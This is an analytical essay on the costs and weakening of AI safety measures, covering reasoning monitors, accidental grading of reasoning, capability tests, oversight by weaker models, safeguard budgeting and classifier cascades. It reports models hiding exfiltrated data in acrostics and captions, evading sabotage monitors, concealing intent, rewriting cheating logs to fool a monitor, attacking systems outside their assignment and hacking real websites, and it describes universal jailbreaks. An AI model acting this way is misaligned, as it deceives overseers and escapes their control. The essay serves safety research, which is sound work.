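With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor could read only the reasoning and when it could read everything. The main cause was that Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes it wrote almost none. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length. It did not close in two of the tests, because Astra gave independent-looking reasons for answers that the researchers' intervention had shifted. Making Astra reason for longer would presumably recover some of the loss, but it would also use more computing power and slow the answers.

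Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor could see only actions and outputs, though part of that improvement is misleading. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra scored better because it hid them less well. It usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions.

OpenAI then instructed the models to carry out sabotage in a reconstruction of its own systems without the monitors noticing. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning. A specialised monitor with access to the full record caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI's production monitoring system did less well, and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

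OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent text, which supports the narrower claim that Anthropic relies on. But the range of tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning has grown greatly. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. As that range grows, the claim covers fewer of the things a developer might worry about.

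OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it respects safety and security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence for this does not depend on readable reasoning. On extremely hard hacking problems, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a decoy system outside its assignment 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags for Astra against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning is less incriminating, the count could fall even if its behaviour has not improved.

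The company promises not to accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate good alignment. It has not published the limit, which could be a minimum share of staged sabotage attempts that must be reported to the security team.

### Accidental training on reasoning

Developers can weaken the monitoring of a model's reasoning through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader, often another model, scores each attempt. If the grader can see the reasoning and gives lower scores when it contains alarming thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing those thoughts while still acting on them. OpenAI found that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving when their reasoning is strongly supervised. Developers therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

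In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to grading during training. OpenAI built a system to detect the problem automatically, ran it over past training, and found affected models. Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had exposed reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, mostly in computer use, office tasks and some science problems, and revised its figures in August after further analysis. The table takes OpenAI's figure from Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and Anthropic's August figures from *Anthropic Risk Report*, where the blogger thezvi quotes them.

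| Model | Share of training attempts affected |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did not substantially harm monitorability. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would have been much more informative.

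Redwood Research mostly agreed after seeing an early draft. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare thoughts. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader punished only those, it would punish about 15 attempts in every million. That is too few to shift the overall monitorability score, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning it. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

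Anthropic's finding was less comforting. In April, it did not know whether the error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It reported that the success rate on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, had risen from about 0% to 3.8% on attempts with long reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's accident was larger or because they used different tests, and neither result supports treating any particular amount of exposure as safe.

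Another post, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, counts the April case as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic. The company has since admitted that it more than once believed it had removed almost every source of exposure and then found more. Automatically scanning every training run, as OpenAI does, seems a modest amount of work to protect a safeguard that both companies depend on.

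A developer that never graded a model's reasoning directly would still have to test the reasoning of each new model. Companies train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model can pick up an older one's habit of leaving things out. Rewarding tidy answers can also make the reasoning tidier. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's greater control over what it writes did not come from any significant direct grading of its reasoning. That control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

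### Capability tests that stop ruling danger out

The cheapest safeguard is a model too weak to do much damage. A developer that can show this doesn't need to pay for a strong classifier, vet its customers or delay the launch. But a capability test can show it only when the model fails. Once the model passes, the test can no longer rule out the danger, but a pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because most tests are easier than the real task.

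Anthropic's tests for automated research have reached that point, so the company relied on a staff survey to judge Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 report. METR (2026) replied in May that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only the evidence in the original report. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field of research. It recommended a larger survey with better questions, and measures that would give earlier warning.

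In its August report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, Anthropic acknowledged that its clearest tests no longer detected gains in ability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before.

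Anthropic had also built a harder test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. It leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench is a big improvement on a saturated test because models can still score higher and the danger level was set in advance. Still, the newer Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so a gap of a few points may not mean much.

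Anthropic was less strict about deciding beforehand which results would cross its written thresholds. The Next Web reports that the threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people planning an attack, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly increase the capabilities of well-resourced groups. That would be hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold under the old wording.

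The new wording may well describe the danger better. thezvi accepts that a company must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. That seems right, because if a company revises a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient. Publishing the result under both the old and new wordings would help a good deal.

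### Applying the stronger safeguards anyway

A developer that can't rule out that a model is dangerous can act as if it had crossed the threshold. Three companies did this in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra protections after the model's technical knowledge triggered an early warning for the same kind of danger.

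This kind of precaution spares the developer a long and possibly inconclusive study of whether novices could build a weapon, but it blocks some harmless users with safeguards that the model may not have needed. That was probably tolerable in 2025 because the companies had already prepared the safeguards and aimed them at a few subjects, so people using a chatbot for spreadsheets would rarely run into a virology filter.

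Failing to rule out danger is far more disruptive when the stronger safeguards aren't ready. It led to extra safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, but to a pause in some of the work on Astra. A developer that expects its tests to saturate within a year therefore has good reason to start building the next safeguards now. Otherwise it will face strong pressure to conclude that the danger can be ruled out.

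Precaution also eventually stops distinguishing between models. Once a developer gives one model the stronger safeguards because it may have passed the threshold for them, nearly all of its successors will get them too. The question then is whether those safeguards are still enough for a model well past the threshold.

### Oversight by a weaker model

Many cheap monitors are older or smaller than the models they watch. Developers save money by keeping the same monitor as they improve the main model, but the capability gap between the two grows with every release.

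Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), tried to measure how oversight is affected when the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. They had language models of different strengths play games in which an overseer tries to catch or outdo an opponent, and rated them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Under Elo, a player who is weaker by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is about 36% at a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200 and 9% at 400. Because a model's rating at a particular game does not rise at the same rate as its general ability, the researchers fitted a separate curve for each game. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for intermediate models that each oversee the next stronger one.

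| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a back door in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimates fell further for stronger systems. The differences between games are at least as useful to a developer as the general decline, because they mean the form of oversight matters as well as the strength of the overseer. Code review, one of the most common uses of a monitor, is among the weaker forms here.

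These are games, and a real monitor may have advantages that a player lacks. It can read the other model's reasoning, and it may need to catch only one of many attempts. OpenAI's results for Astra are some evidence that these advantages matter, since a monitor that could read everything caught nearly all of the staged sabotage. The results also suggest that the problems compound, because a weaker monitor relies on readable reasoning to make up for its lack of ability, so less informative reasoning affects it most.

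Developers can measure the gap more directly by having the new model attack the monitor. Anthropic took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. When Mythos Preview had one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every type of cheating still triggered enough alarms to count as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it brought about 40% of the types below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. Repeating both tests on every new model, with the same monitor, would show how quickly the monitor is becoming less effective. The obvious remedy is a stronger monitor, but at some point it will cost too much to run on everything.

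### Dropping a sound measure or keeping a failed one

A developer that drops a measure too early spends money on a replacement it didn't need, or loses protection while it looks for one. The usual sign of this mistake is that the bad result goes away when someone fixes the test. In one of OpenAI's monitorability tests, on whether a model had permission to act, most of the apparent misses came from the monitor and the grader applying different criteria, not from hidden reasoning. Astra's greater control over its reasoning doesn't appear to be the result of a faulty test, since it showed up in three sets of questions and under eight kinds of instruction.

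It is hard to notice that a measure has failed, because a monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, just like a working monitor with nothing to find. The clearest sign is a problem that the monitor missed and the developer found some other way. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that these runs included three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic's routine monitoring missed the problem, and the company found it only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. A developer should also worry if alarms become rarer just as the model's reasoning gets shorter, or if the safety case depends more on staff opinion with each release.

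Trusting a measure that has failed is usually a worse mistake than replacing one that still works, since it may lead to a catastrophe rather than just a wasted budget. A developer can usually keep a weakened cheap measure running and rely on it less. For example, a reasoning monitor that catches only half of all sabotage is still worth its small running cost. The developer can keep it on, credit it with catching only that half in the safety case, and use a more expensive measure to catch the rest.

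## Comparing measures by the safety they buy for their cost

A developer whose cheap monitor has weakened can usually make up the loss in several ways, but their costs vary widely and it can't afford them all. An obvious approach is to buy the measure that removes the most risk for its cost, then the next best, and so on until money or patience runs out. This works well in some situations, but in others the developer ends up with measures that are each good value but together don't provide enough protection.

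### The safety-usefulness trade-off model

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris set out Redwood Research's safety-usefulness trade-off model, which describes this way of choosing more exactly. The best available combinations of safety and usefulness form a frontier, and how far a developer moves along it depends on its safety budget, meaning how much usefulness it will sacrifice. People who want safer AI can improve the technology so that the same sacrifice gives more safety, for example by building a monitor that catches just as much with half the computing power. They can also persuade the developer to sacrifice more usefulness, which at the extreme means not training or deploying a model whose risks the developer can't control.

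Usefulness can mean several things in the model. One is the developer's speed, so a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20%. Another is the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe, which a careful developer might improve by staying ahead of careless ones. Under that definition, a safety budget can be too large. A developer that cuts the risk from its own AI by one percentage point, but falls so far behind that the risk from others rises by two, has increased the overall risk.

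*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives the frontier mathematically for safety measures that change the model itself. Young assumes that a model represents safety and its abilities as directions in the space of its internal signals. The tax rate is then the squared projection of the safety direction onto the space of abilities, or cos²*θ* if the angle between them is *θ*. At 90 degrees, the developer can make the model safer without losing any ability. At 60 degrees the rate is a quarter, and at zero degrees it is one. The rate measures only lost ability, so it leaves out delay, staff time and annoyed customers.

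Shlegeris first applied his model to a reasonable developer in a hurry. This developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but has to keep building, perhaps because a reckless rival is a year behind. It has little time to spare for safety, so it will choose the measures that add the most safety for the time they take. Somewhat surprisingly, making this developer more capable can lead it to put more effort into safety, because each further gain in speed matters less to it. Shlegeris expects this effect to be fairly weak in practice, since advances reach rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

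The model can also describe a developer that has limited willingness to pay for safety and worries much less about catastrophe than the people pressing it to be careful. The model works best when those people can bargain with the developer directly. For example, if valuable employees threaten to quit, the company might agree to any changes they want up to some total cost. The employees would then pick the changes they think remove the most risk for that cost, and because they work there, they could check that the company kept its promise.

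### Value for money and a fixed standard

In this invented example, a new model has an initial risk of 100, in arbitrary units, and the developer's standard is a risk of at most 10. Measure A costs 1 and removes 60% of the risk. B costs 5 and also removes 60%, while C costs 20 and removes 92%. The measures fail independently, so each removes its share of the risk the others leave. A shared failure, in which one cause defeats several measures at once, would leave more risk. The last column shows the results if a stronger model cuts A's effect to 10%.

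| Measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Remaining risk with A weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| A and B | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| A and C | 21 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| A, B and C | 26 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

A developer that ranks measures by risk removed per unit of cost buys A first, because it removes 60 points of risk for a cost of 1. With A in place, B would remove another 24 points, or 4.8 per unit of cost, while C would remove 36.8, or only 1.8 per unit, so the developer buys B next. It has then spent just 6 and removed 84% of the risk, but the remaining risk is still well above the standard.

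Only C meets the standard on its own, even though it is the worst value of the three. The standard here is a fixed limit on absolute risk, and another kind of standard could lead to a different choice. A developer that has to meet this one needs C, and should probably add A as well. For one more unit of cost, A lowers the remaining risk from 8 to 3.2, which leaves some room for C to be less effective than expected. If C removed only 80% of the risk, C alone would leave 20, but A and C together would leave 8.

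When the stronger model arrives, A and B leave 36 points of risk instead of 16. A is still decent value, because with B already in place it removes 4 points for a cost of 1, which is more per unit of cost than C would remove. A developer that looks only at value for money would sensibly keep A, but it would also still rank C last, even though the remaining risk has more than doubled. The developer can use the ranking to choose its next measure, but it needs a standard to judge whether it has enough.

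Better technology could also change the answer. If researchers improved B so that it removed 80% of the risk at the same price, A and B would leave 8, and the developer could meet the standard at a cost of 6 instead of 20. But once A weakened, the pair would leave 18, and the developer would need C again. *safety tax functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, represents such changes with contours, each showing the safety investment needed to stay within a fixed risk tolerance as AI becomes more capable. The post predicts that the required investment will typically peak at some level of capability and later settle at a lower one. If so, a developer might need its largest safety budget only around the peak.

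Cheaper safety doesn't necessarily reduce risk, either. A post about a related model, *announcing the spt model web app for ai governance*, describes a breakthrough that makes safety cheap but leaves deployed systems just as risky as before. This could happen if developers use the improvement to deploy more dangerous models. With A and C at full strength, a company could start with a model three times as risky as the one in the example and still end up at 9.6, just within the standard.

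### Safeguards that satisfy someone else

The trade-off model fails when a developer adopts safeguards mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff, whose ideas about what is safe may be quite different from the advocate's. A company under pressure from employees who haven't thought much about safety will look for the cheapest way to calm them. It might spend 5 on a widely praised pledge that removes 2% of the risk, and not adopt B. Outside assessors can also distort the choice, because they have to focus on problems they can explain to their audience. Legislators who require a particular safeguard have to choose it in advance, partly for how easily an inspector could verify it, and companies may lobby to change the wording.

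A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid much of this, since companies would then look for the cheapest combination that met the cap. Shlegeris doubts that such a law will come. He expects companies to impose a risk of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would take drastic international action rather than debate which figure to allow. If a law did set a cap and companies reported meeting it, he would suspect their risk assessments before he blamed the cap. In the invented example, an assessor who generously credited A and B with removing 70% each would report a remaining risk of 9, and the company would meet the cap without buying C.

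Shlegeris suggests judging some proposals mainly by political feasibility, which depends on cost but also on how easily people can understand the request, who supports it and whether anyone can check the result. He also favours techniques that would still work at a company that isn't sincerely trying to be safe. One example is AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is trying to cause harm. Outsiders can test these safeguards more reliably than a model's intentions. By the same reasoning, an outside group might do better to demand B than A if it could inspect only B, even though A is cheaper.

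### Expensive safeguards for a few critical tasks

In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen proposes reserving very expensive safeguards for the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1% of all tasks. If a share *f* of actions costs *m* times as much as usual, the total cost rises by a fraction *f*(*m* − 1). Making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive adds about 10% to the total, but making 1% of actions that expensive nearly doubles it. The proposal therefore depends on keeping the share of actions that get these safeguards very small.

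For 100 times the price, a developer could run many checks on each action, or use a different model built for transparency and vetted far more thoroughly. Gooen suggests two ways to separate out the tasks that need this. Developers can learn to recognise them, starting with obvious ones such as building and deploying frontier models or moving a large company's database. They can also redesign the work so that the dangerous part passes through a narrow channel, much as companies let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. A government might require approved agents for certain decisions in AI development.

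In the invented example, the developer could afford C if the risk were concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose 1% of tasks carry 90% of the risk, and C's cost is proportional to how much work it covers. The developer could then run A and B on everything and C only on that 1%, for a total cost of 6.2, much cheaper than using C everywhere. The remaining risk would be about 2.8, well within the standard.

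The savings disappear if the developer can't identify the critical tasks in advance. If C covers tasks that account for only half of the critical risk, the remaining risk rises to 9.4, barely within the standard. If A then weakens, the remaining risk rises to 21. Developers have misjudged where the danger was, as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring showed. The test runs in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites probably wouldn't have been on anyone's list of critical tasks either.

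Harm may also build up across ordinary tasks. An agent could put a slight weakness into each of a thousand routine code changes, and an attacker could split a dangerous project into questions that all look like homework. If the critical 1% of tasks in the example carried only 30% of the risk, the developer would end up at 11.6 and miss the standard, even if it identified every critical task. Gooen accepts that risk might be spread too widely for his proposal to work, but doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort.

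A commenter under the post asked which tasks counted as the top few per cent, since developers already run classifiers on every prompt and watch their strongest models most closely. The reply was that those classifiers mainly stop openly hazardous requests, such as how to make a bomb, while the proposal also covers legitimate work with very high stakes. Gooen's argument seems strongest for that kind of work, especially where an agent needs a password or a payment approval to do damage, because the developer can put the expensive check there. It is much weaker for research and advice, where the dangerous part doesn't have to pass through a single point.

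### The preference for measures that are quick to adopt

A measure that will take five years to develop is useless to a developer that needs it next month, however much safety it would provide for its cost. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that Google DeepMind therefore prefers "anytime" measures, which it could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. They think it plausible that by 2030 an AI system will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into how companies already train and run models. They accept that many of these measures are improvised and unpolished, because other approaches might give stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time.

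Trade-offs remain even with this preference. An agent that checks with its user before every irreversible action is safer but more tiresome to use. Limiting how freely a model explores during training makes it less likely to discover ways to cheat, but also less likely to find creative solutions. Shah and colleagues want researchers to quantify these trade-offs and look for designs that reduce them.

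In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's safety team has changed its focus. The team used to favour conceptual approaches that it hoped would work even for superintelligent AI, and it avoided the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main model. It now chooses projects it expects to carry over to future systems and works with the Gemini teams to get them into the product. One reason is that near-future versions of Gemini might drive AI research, so aligning those versions could matter a great deal.

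The team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, used to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal signals into meaningful features. They moved most of their effort elsewhere after finding mainly negative results on practical tasks, so those results mattered at least as much to the decision as the preference for speed. Since then they have worked on activation probes, among other things, and helped put Google's safeguards against misuse into production. The team has kept some longer-term work, including research on debate, in which AI systems challenge each other's claims so that a weaker judge can oversee them.

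A measure that is cheap to run can still take time to install. Shah and Farquhar describe adding probes as quite a complex change in production, because it affects many parts of Google's infrastructure, and they credit the company's safety framework with prompting an early start. A developer that considered only the running cost might assume it could add probes the week it needed them.

If developers prefer quick measures, the slow ones may never be developed. In the invented example, the developer can adopt C when A weakens only because somebody has already developed C. If all the researchers had spent the previous three years improving A and B, which the company could use at once, it would have to accept a risk of 36 or hold back the model. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that the field also invest in slower, less certain research that could provide more safety,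 such as formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties. But they leave such work out of their own approach. They also acknowledge that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new kind of AI replaced today's.

A developer can make the opposite mistake and put too much into research that may never produce a usable safeguard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to work out how models compute their answers, warns that this research could draw resources away from measures that reduce risk sooner. It recommends using behavioural safeguards now while the research continues, and comparing the extra safety from any large investment with what the same resources could achieve elsewhere. The advice is reasonable, but the comparison will favour measures whose effects have already been tested. A developer could correct for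 this by reserving part of its research budget for measures it doesn't expect to use for several years.

### Which costs developers publish

Outsiders comparing real measures can find some figures for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the approximate overhead of OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's classifiers. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) puts the overhead of Anthropic's newer classifier system at about 1%. Developers seem to publish much less about lost sales, staff time and the cost of delays.

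Anthropic has started to report how it divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists this division as one of three sets of figures that the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The company called this figure conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

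Anthropic also screens every action that its internal research agents take. In August, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion actions, or about one in 47,000. To estimate how much this slowed work, the company would have to find out how many of the blocked actions were harmless and how much time the agents and their users lost.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the prospectus, although it called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company reported total computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Taking 6% of that total would not give its safety spending, because the total includes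 serving customers and the 6% covers only research. Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, but the cost of that delay is hard to estimate.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do this, while one trying to impress a regulator has a reason to exaggerate the costs.

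Existing promises of transparency do little to change this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to publish the scope of its tests, their results, its reasons for deploying a model and, above the High threshold, information about safeguards. OpenAI could do all of that without disclosing what any measure costs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that publishing more could be dangerous, because rivals who saw a developer suddenly put more computing power into internal AI research might start to race. It also warns that developers may be reluctant to release stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. Outsiders would then lack good figures for a measure's effect as well as its cost.

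A safeguard's cost depends not only on how much computing power it uses but also on what else the developer would have done with that power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. If extra safety research takes computing power from customers, they get less service now. If it takes computing power from capability research, customers wait longer for better models and for the extra service the company can provide once that research is finished and its computers are free. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, taking the power from capability research sacrifices less if finishing that research would raise the value of customers' service by less than 34%. Above that threshold, taking it from customers sacrifices less. The exact threshold depends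 on uncertain assumptions about growth and risk, but giving up the same hour of computing could plausibly cost one developer much more than another.

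## Using a cheap check to decide when to run an expensive one

A developer that can't afford to run its best safeguard on everything can use a cascade, in which a cheap check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the more expensive safeguard. The developer doesn't have to list the dangerous tasks in advance, because the cheap check picks out individual exchanges as they happen.

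Engineers used cascades long before chatbots. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, developed one for problems such as finding faces in images, where almost nothing the detector examines is a face. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a very simple classifier keeps every face but also lets through 50% of the image patches without one. A slightly more complex classifier reduces that share to 20%, and a third reduces it to 2%. The simple classifier would be useless alone, but it halves the work for the others. Chatbot traffic suits the same approach because nearly all of it is harmless.

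### What a cascade costs and catches

When a user sends a request, the cheap check scores how harmful the exchange looks. If the score is above a threshold, the expensive check runs and determines whether to block the exchange. Otherwise, the conversation continues. The cheap check can also keep running while the model writes its answer, so an exchange that starts innocently may still trigger the expensive check.

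Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per exchange as

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and *f* is the share of exchanges that the cheap check escalates. They measure *f* on harmless traffic alone, on the assumption that harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the bill. If the cheap check costs 1, the expensive one costs 100 and the cheap check escalates 5% of traffic, the average cost is 6. Running the expensive check on everything would cost 100.

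The cost of the cheap check also limits how much a cascade can save. If the cheap check costs a third as much as the expensive one, the cascade can cut the bill by at most a factor of three, even if it escalates almost nothing. If the cheap check is nearly free, the saving depends almost entirely on *f*, so escalating 5% of traffic cuts the bill about 20-fold.

The share of harmful exchanges that a cascade catches is

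*d*₁ × *d*₂

where *d*₁ is the share that the cheap check escalates and *d*₂ is the share of those escalated cases that the expensive check catches. If *d*₁ is 98% and *d*₂ is 95%, the cascade catches about 93%. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the expensive check misses 49 and never examines another 20. A perfect expensive check would still leave those 20.

The developer has to measure *d*₂ on escalated cases, because the two checks may make similar mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 50 are real problems. The first check catches 45 of them and raises 285 false alarms. A second check, working only on those 330 cases and making independent errors, leaves about 38 real problems and 29 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real rises from 14% to 57%, but the second check misses about seven real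 problems that the first one caught. If the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, all the false alarms remain. The review concludes that two prompts to the same underlying model work as a single detector and add delay.

### Many false alarms, few misses

A false alarm from the cheap check triggers one unnecessary run of the expensive check, and the user may notice only a short delay. But if the cheap check misses something harmful, the expensive check never runs and can't correct the mistake. A developer should therefore set the cheap check's threshold much lower than it would if the check blocked users directly.

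Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. With a strict threshold, the cheap check escalates 1% of traffic and catches 80 of the 100. With a loose threshold, it escalates 10% and catches 98. At the prices above, loosening the threshold raises the average cost per exchange from 2 to 11, which is still about a ninth of the cost of running the expensive check on everything. Most developers worried about catastrophic misuse should prefer the loose threshold.

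Activation probes are better suited to deciding when to run a more thorough check than to working alone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as some requests for medical advice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor they tested caught 55%. Neither is good enough to block users by itself. At false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, the probe caught far more than it did at 1%.

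Such a loose threshold limits how much compute the probe can save, though. The false-positive rate on real traffic is nearly the same as *f* because almost everything is harmless. Escalating 20% to 40% of exchanges would reduce compute by a factor of at most 2.5 to 5, even if the probe itself used none.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the language model only the cases where the probe was least certain, then averaging the two scores. For a fixed computing budget, this could beat either method alone. Even a language model that performed worse than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two made different kinds of mistakes.

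A developer can also screen for subject matter before it looks for harm. OpenAI has used a fast classifier that detects only whether content concerns biology, followed by a check that takes more compute if it does. Nearly all of a biologist's harmless questions will reach the second check, so the compute this screening requires depends on how many biologists use the product. OpenAI also uses probes that take little compute to decide when to run more demanding checks on its agents.

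### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best publicly documented example of a developer moving from an expensive check to a cascade. The company built them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, where a single prompting strategy gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Such a strategy could help someone through all the steps of making a weapon.

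Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours of these attacks, known as red teaming.

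The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic trained a lighter version. This raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of production traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not the lighter version. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

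*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing showed separate classifiers for requests and answers could miss harm visible only when the two were read together. Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that reads the whole exchange. It seemed stronger, but it used a larger model to check the answers and cost 50% more than the pair it replaced. Anthropic then had to choose between a cheaper safeguard with known weaknesses and a better one that would be hard to afford.

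### From a 50% increase to a 40-fold cut

Anthropic's first cascade put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If we set the larger classifier's cost per exchange at 1, the formula gives an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

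The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single classifier for whole exchanges, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. Anthropic had also moved the larger classifier to a newer model and made its software more efficient, which together cut the cost threefold. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts. The gap may be due to rounding, or the formula may leave out fixed costs.

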